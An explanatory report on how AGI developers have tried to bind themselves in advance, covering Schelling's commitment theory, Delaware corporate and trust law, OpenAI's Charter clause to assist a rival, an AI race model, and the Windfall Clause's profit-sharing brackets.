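# How AGI developers tried to bind themselves in advance: charters, windfall clauses, capped profit and benefit trusts

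## What a commitment device is, and how a company can bind itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the work people do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build it. Since 2014, some of them and researchers who advised them have proposed ways to bind the companies before the money and competitive pressure arrive. One proposal would have a company give away part of any enormous profit. Others would cap what investors can earn, let a trust choose directors, or require a company to stop work under stated conditions.

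Arrangements of this sort are commitment devices: a company makes them now so that choosing differently later becomes costly or impossible.

### Why anyone gives up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by losing the freedom to give way. In his example, a buyer wants a house for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. Announcing "not a cent more" achieves nothing, because both of them know he would pay $17,000 rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. A seller who can see the bet must take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

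Schelling also saw the weakness in this. The seller can find the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave that person with nothing. Under a contract like this, the seller negotiates with whoever can release the buyer. If the buyer had bet with many people, the seller would find a release much harder to arrange.

Someone without a contract can stake their reputation on a promise instead, but according to Schelling this works only if the audience learns both what the person promised and what they then did. The terms must also be specific. If nobody can say exactly what would count as compliance, the person can reinterpret the promise when keeping it starts to hurt.

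The house buyer binds himself against an opponent, while an AI company is mostly binding its own future management and the investors who will press that management. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling wrote that he had also been applying self-commitment to problems of self-management. One example from the 1956 essay fits both uses. A time lock on a bank vault stops the manager from opening it, so threatening the manager is pointless. A board that has no power to sell the company's mission is in a similar position when someone offers a good price for it.

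### The case for promising early

A promise to donate part of vast profits costs little while those profits are distant and unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. It gives the example of a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and that would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted at about 10% a year, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019. Since the firm had only a 1% chance of owing them, the expected cost was about $650 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

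Companies also have more reason to commit to sharing while no one knows which of them will win. If five companies have equal chances of a decisive lead, each may prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a one-in-five chance of taking them all. Once one company is ahead, it no longer has this reason to share. *Superintelligence 28*, an online summary of a chapter from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the same reason for starting to collaborate early, but notes that few people at that stage think the project important enough to bother. In *The Windfall Clause*, the longer report on the proposal, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expected talks to produce better decisions if they were held before some parties had become much richer and others resentful.

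If the chance of success rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises tenfold, to about $6.5 billion. A firm that is already earning the profits faces the full $488 billion a year. A low expected cost makes the promise easy to sign but doesn't show that the firm will keep it. The 2020 report also acknowledged that a company gets no practice in keeping a promise that lies dormant for decades, so it may resist more strongly as the date of payment nears.

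*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model of firms racing to deploy powerful AI. In the model, firms gained from joining a Windfall Clause under a wide range of conditions and rarely wished to leave, even after learning one another's capabilities. This offers some reassurance, but a firm would be more tempted to leave when asked to give up profits it already held than when it learned that a rival was ahead. Bova, Müller and Harack also stressed that firms must find the commitments credible in the first place. That credibility usually comes from the law.

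### Who can sue and who can amend

Company directors owe fiduciary duties, legal duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors of an ordinary corporation to try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders. They may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

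This does not stop an ordinary company from making generous promises. Courts defer heavily to directors' business judgment, and they judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the Windfall Clause, a promise to donate windfall profits, is lawful for the same reason that stock options are. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The sum looks absurd as pay for running a company of that size, but the grant was reasonable when the board made it.

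The harder problem is standing, the right to bring a case. A court will generally hear the other party to a contract, a stockholder with a claim against the directors, or a public official with authority over the matter, but not a citizen whose only complaint is that an AI company has dropped its principles. Some of the seven legal instruments below give someone standing and others do not. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

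A company can make a **published statement** of its principles. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which pledges to stop competing with a rival project that is close to AGI and assist it instead. Ordinarily, nobody can sue to make a company keep such a statement, though investors or consumers may have a claim if the company misled them. Management can rewrite the statement at any time. It binds the company through its reputation, as Schelling described.

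A company can bind itself by **contract**. The other party can sue to enforce it, and the two parties can amend it whenever they both agree. Even a bare promise to give to charity can be binding. O'Keefe and colleagues relied on a widely cited restatement of American contract law under which a charity can enforce such a promise without proving that it acted in reliance on it, although California and New York do require some such action. They also thought a court would be very unlikely to cancel payments to an innocent recipient because a stockholder objected. As in the house sale, the weakness is that the company can pay a single counterparty to release it.

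A company can bind itself with **a clause in its certificate of incorporation**, the document it files with the state to set out its share classes and voting rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company except as the law or the certificate provides otherwise, so a clause can remove a decision from the board's control. Stockholders can sue if the directors ignore it. Changing the clause normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares, and the certificate can require more. The clause does little to bind founders who hold that majority.

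**A special share class.** The certificate can create shares that give their holder almost no money but the right to choose directors. The holder can go to court if the company disregards that right, and Delaware law generally requires the class to approve any amendment that would harm its special rights. But the drafters can provide another way out. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a share class that the three helped design for Anthropic and that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can override.

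**Public benefit corporation (PBC) status** changes the directors' duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation.

That duty is hard to enforce. The affected people cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Stockholders can sue if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. (For a company worth $500 billion, listing therefore lowers the threshold from $10 billion of stock to $2 million.) Even then, under a safe harbour, a director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board must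 report to stockholders on the company's public benefit every two years, but need not publish the report unless the company's own documents require it.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, first ruled on these duties in July 2026. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.* (2026), stockholders of a PBC challenged its directors over a sale of control. Directors selling an ordinary company must seek the highest price reasonably available, under a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. The court held that this rule does not dictate how PBC directors must behave. It left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other decisions, because the stockholders had not pleaded enough to defeat the safe harbour. The court also suggested that the directors' process would have survived closer review, according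 to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

So PBC directors may turn down the best offer for the sake of the mission, but the ruling does not oblige them to. PBC status is also easy to leave. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote to drop it, but the current subchapter requires no special vote, so a company can drop it with an ordinary amendment to its certificate. On enforcement alone, PBC status ranks below a well-drafted share class.

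**Nonprofit ownership.** A nonprofit has no stockholders. Board members of a charitable nonprofit cannot take a share of its earnings, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability explained in The Conversation (2026). When a nonprofit owns a company, this ban covers what the nonprofit receives from the company, but outside investors can still collect their share of its profits.

The state attorney general polices charities on the public's behalf. The office can investigate, sue a board that strays from its charitable purpose, and object when a board tries to move charitable assets into private hands. Directors can often sue too, donors can in limited circumstances, and members of the public generally cannot. The board can usually amend the nonprofit's governing documents, but assets already dedicated to charity stay dedicated to it. OpenAI therefore had to reach an agreement with the attorneys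 general of California and Delaware in 2025 before it could restructure. Enforcement depends heavily on one public office, which has other work to do and may prefer to settle.

Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A **purpose trust** exists to achieve an aim and may have no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. This person is the "enforcer" in Delaware's statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The trust's founding document can name an enforcer, and the Court of Chancery can appoint one if no named enforcer is left. Someone with a specific interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general public interest is not enough. The founding document may also give one person the exclusive right to sue.

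A trust is harder to exit than the other instruments. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) sets out the only ways to change a trust's purpose. If enforcers are serving, the usual way requires written consent or non-objection from each of them, unless the founding document says otherwise. But a trust controls only what it owns, so if stockholders can cancel the voting rights of its share, strict trust law won't preserve its power over the company.

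### Four questions and four outcomes

The name of an instrument therefore says fairly little about how tightly a company is bound. Four questions say more:

1. What is the trigger, meaning the event that makes the commitment bind? A trigger such as "AGI" invites the reinterpretation Schelling warned of, and it matters who decides that the event has happened.
2. What does the commitment require once it binds? Giving up 20% of a profit is easier to check than "assisting" a rival.
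3. Who is the enforcer, with the legal right or the practical power to make the company comply? Employees who threaten to resign may count for more than a stockholder with a lawsuit.
4. What is the exit rule? This is the procedure for changing or ending the commitment, including whose consent it needs. A company that can leave by its own decision has made a statement of intent.

This report also uses four terms to describe the history of a commitment, and all four can apply to the same one. A company has *adopted* a commitment when it has publicly made it or made it legally binding; a proposal in a research paper does not count. A commitment has been *tested* only if the company stood to lose money or a competitive advantage by keeping it, whether or not the company then kept it. A company has *weakened* a commitment when it keeps part of it but narrows the duty, sets a later trigger or makes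 exit easier. It has *abandoned* a commitment when it no longer accepts the obligation, whether or not it says so.

The main cases, by date:

- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, a London AI company whose founders want independent oversight of their technology.
- 2018: OpenAI's Charter pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.
- 2019: OpenAI caps its investors' returns.
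- 2019: OpenAI's contract with Microsoft keeps AGI out of Microsoft's licence.
- 2019–2020: The Windfall Clause papers propose an advance promise to give away extreme profits.
- 2023: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, incorporates as a public benefit corporation.
- 2023: OpenAI pledges computing power to safety research, and Anthropic pledges to pause if its safeguards fall behind.
- 2023: Anthropic sets up its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
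- November 2023: OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its capped-profit interests into ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation.

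## OpenAI's pledge to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. Most of the document makes general commitments to spread the benefits of AGI widely, do safety research, stay at the leading edge and cooperate with other institutions. In a much more specific passage, OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore committed that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

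A company that honoured the stop-and-assist clause would leave the race just when winning looked most valuable. OpenAI later used the clause to reassure the public. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The essay words the clause a little more mildly, as assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them.

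### What the words require

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". Its commitments elsewhere in the Charter, to use AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid undue concentrations of power, offer some guidance. The term could still be read strictly enough to exclude a company that answers to ordinary shareholders, or loosely enough to include almost any laboratory with a suitable mission statement.

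"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, which is hard to verify from outside. OpenAI named no test for it, such as an independent audit, a minimum share of spending on safety, or a record of delaying risky releases. A rival has to meet both conditions, so the clause leaves OpenAI free to race a careless rival that is close to AGI.

"Comes close" is even harder to apply, despite the suggested odds. Suppose five companies are level, and there is a 90% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If "success" means getting there first, each company has an 18% chance, and no rival comes near the threshold. If it means building AGI at all within two years, all five might pass the threshold, including OpenAI, and it is unclear who should assist whom. The clause makes most sense when one project is well ahead, and gives little guidance in a close race, where the pressure to cut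 corners is greatest.

OpenAI also wrote only that a "typical" trigger "might be" these odds, so it can use a different threshold. It did not say who would estimate the odds or when.

"Stop competing" could mean closing a research programme or only withdrawing one product. "Assisting" could mean sending staff, lending computing power or sharing research. The case-by-case agreements would settle these details, and the rival's only formal role is to accept or refuse their terms. OpenAI decides whether the rival qualifies, how close it is to AGI and what help to offer.

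### What legal force the clause has

Members of the public ordinarily cannot sue over the Charter because it is a published statement, and its reference to OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity does not change that. A rival that believed it qualified for OpenAI's help would also struggle in court, because it gave OpenAI nothing in return for the promise and courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement whose main terms the parties have not yet settled.

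For some years the Charter had an indirect legal role. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, which put the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". An investor who lost money because OpenAI stopped to help a rival would therefore have had a weak complaint. This protected managers who chose to honour the clause, but it did not force them to do so or give the rival a legal claim.

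That agreement belonged to the capped-profit structure, which OpenAI replaced with a public benefit corporation in its October 2025 recapitalization. The old wording about profit does not carry over automatically. Any priority the mission now has over profit comes from the new company's documents and the terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained.

OpenAI is free to rewrite the clause but seems not to have done so for years. Simon Willison traced the wording of OpenAI's AGI commitments on his weblog and found the Charter unchanged since at least March 2019.

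### Why help a rival win

The reasoning behind the clause has a mathematical counterpart that is five years older. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
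- µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory.

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it considers a rival's success as good as its own.

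Suppose µ is 1 and two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Their enmity is 1 and both have set safety at 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.5, where the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster.

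With half the enmity, a team that makes the same small cut from complete safety gains 0.01 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.005, and still loses 0.005. Neither team has a reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, they settle at a safety level of µ/(*e* × *n*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams at full enmity, the level falls to 0.2, so the risk is 80%.

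Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with µ at 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. When teams know every team's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead is dangerous.

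### What the clause changes in the race

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in building safe and beneficial AGI. In the model's terms, OpenAI is claiming to have low enmity towards a careful rival. A rival that believes this claim has less reason to fear that OpenAI will cut corners to win.

Once the clause binds, it also removes a competitor. In a race at full enmity between three teams that know one another's capabilities, the leader might have a capability of 0.9, OpenAI 0.8 and the third team 0.4. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team, here 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%. If OpenAI stops competing, the lead becomes 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If OpenAI's help also raises the leader's capability to 1.0, the risk falls to 40%.

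The benefit depends heavily on the third team, which has promised nothing. If that team is at 0.75 instead of 0.4, OpenAI's withdrawal reduces the risk only from 90% to 85%. One company's promise to step aside therefore reduces the risk much more in a race between two teams than in a race among many.

The clause does not change µ, which depends on the technology. It also does not change other companies' attitudes, whereas the model assumes that every team has the same level of enmity. The teams in the model care only about who builds AI and whether it goes well. They have no investors to repay or staff whose shares would lose value, so the model omits much of the pressure a real company would face when the time came to stop competing.

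To apply the clause, OpenAI also has to learn a good deal about a rival's progress, since it must judge whether the rival is close to AGI. In the model, teams are safest when they don't know how far along the others are. This objection carries less weight now that companies publish test results with every major release, because teams already know much about each other's progress.

The model does not include antitrust law. A company may generally leave a market on its own, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between two leading competitors that one will stop competing. A merger between them would also face review. Safety is not an easy defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. OpenAI did not address antitrust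 law in the Charter. The "case-by-case agreements" might therefore need government approval, or a form that does not end competition, such as a research licence. The clause also gives managers who are reluctant to stop competing a respectable legal reason to delay.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

In November 2023, days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former OpenAI executive. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cites two people briefed on the matter who said the board offered him Altman's job and raised a possible merger. Amodei turned down both. OpenAI declined to comment.

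The directors disagree about how serious the merger talks were. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a board member during the talks, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about a merger, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, he blamed "practical obstacles" for the talks' collapse, recalled that other directors were much more supportive than he was, and named Helen Toner as the director who suggested the merger. Toner publicly denied arranging the board's call with Anthropic and disputed his recollection that the other directors favoured merging.

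A merger with Anthropic would have been the fullest kind of assistance, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But it is not clear that the board was applying the clause. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, described the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. The Charter's trigger is how near a rival is to AGI, not a vacancy at the top of OpenAI.

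The episode is still the best evidence of how the clause might work in practice. The rival's chief executive could refuse, and did. Marketing AI Institute made a plausible guess that the "practical obstacles" probably lay in the two companies' complicated agreements with their investors. If it is right, earlier contracts could hinder a board that wanted to combine with a rival.

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and argued that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no. The stop-and-assist clause describes one such circumstance, since OpenAI could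 fulfil its mission by helping somebody else succeed. The executives' reaction suggests that it would be hard to persuade a large company to act on the clause.

### Whether a rival had met the trigger by 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was a much stronger candidate for OpenAI to assist. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, put Anthropic's valuation in April at $800 billion, equal to OpenAI's. Critics argued in March that the pledge's condition had already been met, because Altman's own timelines made AGI likely soon and a rival's model ranked above OpenAI's.

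The argument has some force because it uses OpenAI's own forecasts instead of a critic's. But OpenAI's forecasts of its own progress don't show that a rival will soon build AGI. For example, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a 2026 post, gives the company's internal belief that its own AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Rankings compare only released models, so a company's best unreleased model may be stronger or weaker than its position implies. The leader may also change within weeks.

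The March argument also holds only if the leading rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic presents itself as both, but OpenAI would have to agree, and there was little sign in early 2026 that it saw Anthropic as a project to assist. In February, as Desmarais recounts, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered military access to its AI, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, taking up business that Anthropic had lost over a question of principle.

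The argument made a good case that OpenAI owed the public an assessment, though it did not prove that the clause bound OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to the argument, or to have ever said publicly which rivals, if any, would qualify.

OpenAI's own announcements later made the question more pressing. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it said probably marks the onset of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing with the words in that title. OpenAI also claimed to have overtaken Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*).

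The clause applies only when a rival is ahead. OpenAI has no obligation under it if OpenAI builds AGI first, and it made no matching promise to slow down when it leads. Yet the two claims together are awkward for the company, because it can only have overtaken Anthropic if Anthropic had been ahead. If Astra does mark the arrival of AGI, then shortly before its launch Anthropic was leading a company on the verge of AGI. Anthropic's odds of success within two years would surely have been better than even, which would have met the timing part of the trigger.

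OpenAI could deny that Anthropic qualifies on values or safety, or say that Anthropic led only in released products. It could also retreat from the claim about AGI, for which the evidence is thin under the Charter's definition. The newsletter techtrenches.dev noted that the launch scores came from closed problems with answer keys, and that OpenAI had left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. The Charter's definition requires a system to outperform people "at most economically valuable work", so the system should be tested on such work. High scores in mathematics and puzzles are not enough to show that it meets the definition, and the inference about Anthropic therefore depends on OpenAI's marketing being accurate.

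### The April 2026 principles

Between the March argument and the Astra launch, Altman published a new account of how OpenAI makes decisions. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April, lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The post keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it omits the stop-and-assist clause and does not mention the Charter.

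The nearest passage is under "resilience". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" so that serious problems are sufficiently solved before it proceeds further. The two texts compare as follows:

| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful, value-aligned rival comes close to AGI first | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems need solving |
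| What OpenAI does | Stops competing and starts assisting | Collaborates with others before going further |
| Strength of the wording | "We commit" | "We expect" |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| How the text can change | No stated procedure | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why |

The newer wording is broader in that it could lead OpenAI to hold back its own work even when it is ahead, which the 2018 clause never required. But an expectation of collaboration is much easier to satisfy than a promise to stop competing. Joint research or a shared safety standard might be enough, and OpenAI could keep competing with the same partners for customers.

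### Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge

Desmarais read the post as the end of the pledge and wrote in a heading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also described a shift, from the Charter's concern with safety towards sharing economic gains. Brevity is unlikely to explain the omission, since Altman discussed data centres, new economic models and the release of GPT-2.

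The new principles also sit badly with the old promise. Altman's central worry in 2026 is that "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence. In a post on his personal blog that month, which Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted nobody to hold it. Under the stop-and-assist clause, two of the strongest developers would combine their efforts behind one project. That makes a race less dangerous and leaves fewer hands on the technology. Someone who now fears concentration more than racing has a reason to drop the clause. (The tension was there from the start, since OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid undue concentrations of power.)

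OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. A copy of its website dated 16 August 2026, almost four months after Altman's post, still included the full clause, and Franzen linked to the Charter for OpenAI's definition of AGI on the day of the Astra launch. Desmarais read the post as a new edition of the Charter, but that is an assumption, because Altman did not describe his principles as a replacement. He also announced no repeal, although he promised to be open about changes to OpenAI's operating principles.

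OpenAI has also kept some of the thinking behind the clause. *Built for broad benefit* favours an organisation that would let the world coordinate, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", an idea that came up again in the industry's calls for a slowdown later in 2026. Such coordination could deal with the third team in the race model, which one company's promise cannot. But OpenAI would be slowing down alongside its competitors rather than giving way to one of them, as it pledged to do in the Charter.

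OpenAI's pledge seems weakened rather than abandoned. OpenAI still publishes it, and no one has shown that a rival met all its conditions and that OpenAI then refused to help. But its chief executive has set out company principles that omit the promise and include a much softer duty instead. A careful rival deciding how much safety work it can do without falling behind would be unwise to count on OpenAI to stop competing.

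## The Windfall Clause, and the giving pledges made instead

The Windfall Clause is much more exact than OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, which left almost every detail to be decided later. A company that signed such a clause could calculate what it owed from its own accounts.

Nick Bostrom suggested what he called a windfall clause in a few lines of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted developers to accept early on that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should benefit everyone. A company that adopted the clause could accept this and still reward its investors. Shareholders would receive all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and humanity would receive the rest.

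The idea was then delayed because it was unclear whether directors could lawfully promise away so much of the stockholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe took up that question during an internship in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*. In January 2020, he and five colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published the full report on the proposal. OpenAI was one of its funders.

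### How the payment works

O'Keefe and colleagues describe an arrangement with four steps:

1. Before any windfall is in sight, an AI firm signs a contract with a "distributor", a body that will receive the money and spend it for the public's benefit.
2. Each year the firm adds up its profits before tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and divides the total by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A body such as the World Bank supplies the second figure.
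3. The firm applies a set of rates to its profits, as a taxpayer does with income tax brackets.
4. It pays the result to the distributor.

The report offers one set of brackets as an illustration. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these dollar amounts:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | The same slice in dollars | Share of the slice the firm gives away |
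|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Take a firm that earns $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion, or about 10% of its profit. The payment is tiny for a smaller firm and enormous for a larger one:

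| Annual profit | Payment | Share of total profit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |
| $18 trillion | $5.17 trillion | 28.7% |

O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any firm reaching the top bracket, because a firm with a 20% profit margin would have to take in at least half of all the revenue in the world to get there.

"The Windfall Clause" measures profits against world output because a fixed ceiling like Bostrom's could become outdated. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a trillion dollars would be a much less remarkable profit. Because each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, a firm that earns more always keeps more.

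The 1% bracket raises little money, and a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about that share of its profits. The bracket is partly meant to get the firm and the distributor used to the arrangement while the sums are small. It also has a legal use, since a firm that has made small payments for years will struggle to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

### Who would owe anything in 2026

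In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above the threshold of 0.1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06%.

The AI boom has changed this. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported net income of about $120 billion for its financial year ending in January 2026, and roughly $140 billion before tax. If it had signed the illustrative clause, it would owe 1% of its pre-tax profit above $120 billion, or about $200 million. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, made nearly $160 billion before tax in 2025 and would owe about $400 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because neither earns close to $120 billion in profit.

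A chip maker and an AI developer have both reached the practice bracket, but no company is close to a windfall as the report defines it. Nvidia's profit would have to grow more than eightfold before the 20% rate applied to any of it.

The illustrative brackets count all of a company's profits, including the advertising profits that make up much of Alphabet's total. A clause limited to "AI profits" would match its purpose more closely, but it would also give accountants a great deal of room to decide which profits came from AI.

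Under the clause's brackets, the amount owed depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Suppose AI profits reach 9% of world output, or $10.8 trillion a year. If one firm earns all of it, that firm owes about $1.93 trillion. If ten firms earn equal shares, each stays below the threshold at 1% of world output, and together they owe $96 billion, about a twentieth as much. O'Keefe and colleagues aimed the clause at extreme concentration, and they say other policies would have to deal with the rest. But AI profits already go to chip makers, cloud companies and several competing developers, so an outcome in which many firms share the profits deserves as much attention as the one they planned for.

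### Who would hand out the money

The distributor has to spend the money well, resist corruption and have some claim to speak for the people it serves. It also has to be acceptable to the firms, or none of them will sign. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possibilities but did not choose one.

A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to sue the managers if they strayed from its purpose, so enforcement would not depend on a state attorney general.

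Under a **Windfall Trust**, every living person would be an equal beneficiary. The trust could pay people directly or invest for future generations, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account as they can in an ordinary trust. The trust might also use its money to buy the firm or its technology, which would return some of the windfall to investors.

An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. Its board might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

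These designs would give very different people power over what could be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The expert fund would probably do more good per dollar than equal payments to everyone, rich and poor. The Windfall Trust has a simpler claim to legitimacy, because nobody has to decide who deserves the money.

### Whether directors may sign

Delaware allows corporations to give to charity if the gift is reasonable. Delaware courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a corporation deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income, but they have applied that limit flexibly. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, a dispute over Occidental Petroleum's donations to a museum, one side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the donations without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues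 found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

A firm deep in the 20% bracket would exceed the 10% guide. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs, as with Mark Zuckerberg's stock options. Directors can weigh that cost against benefits such as public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that a government will seize the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with strong reputations for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with poor ones. That figure may not apply to AI researchers, because rival firms keep bidding up their pay, but directors need only reasonably believe that the promise helps the company.

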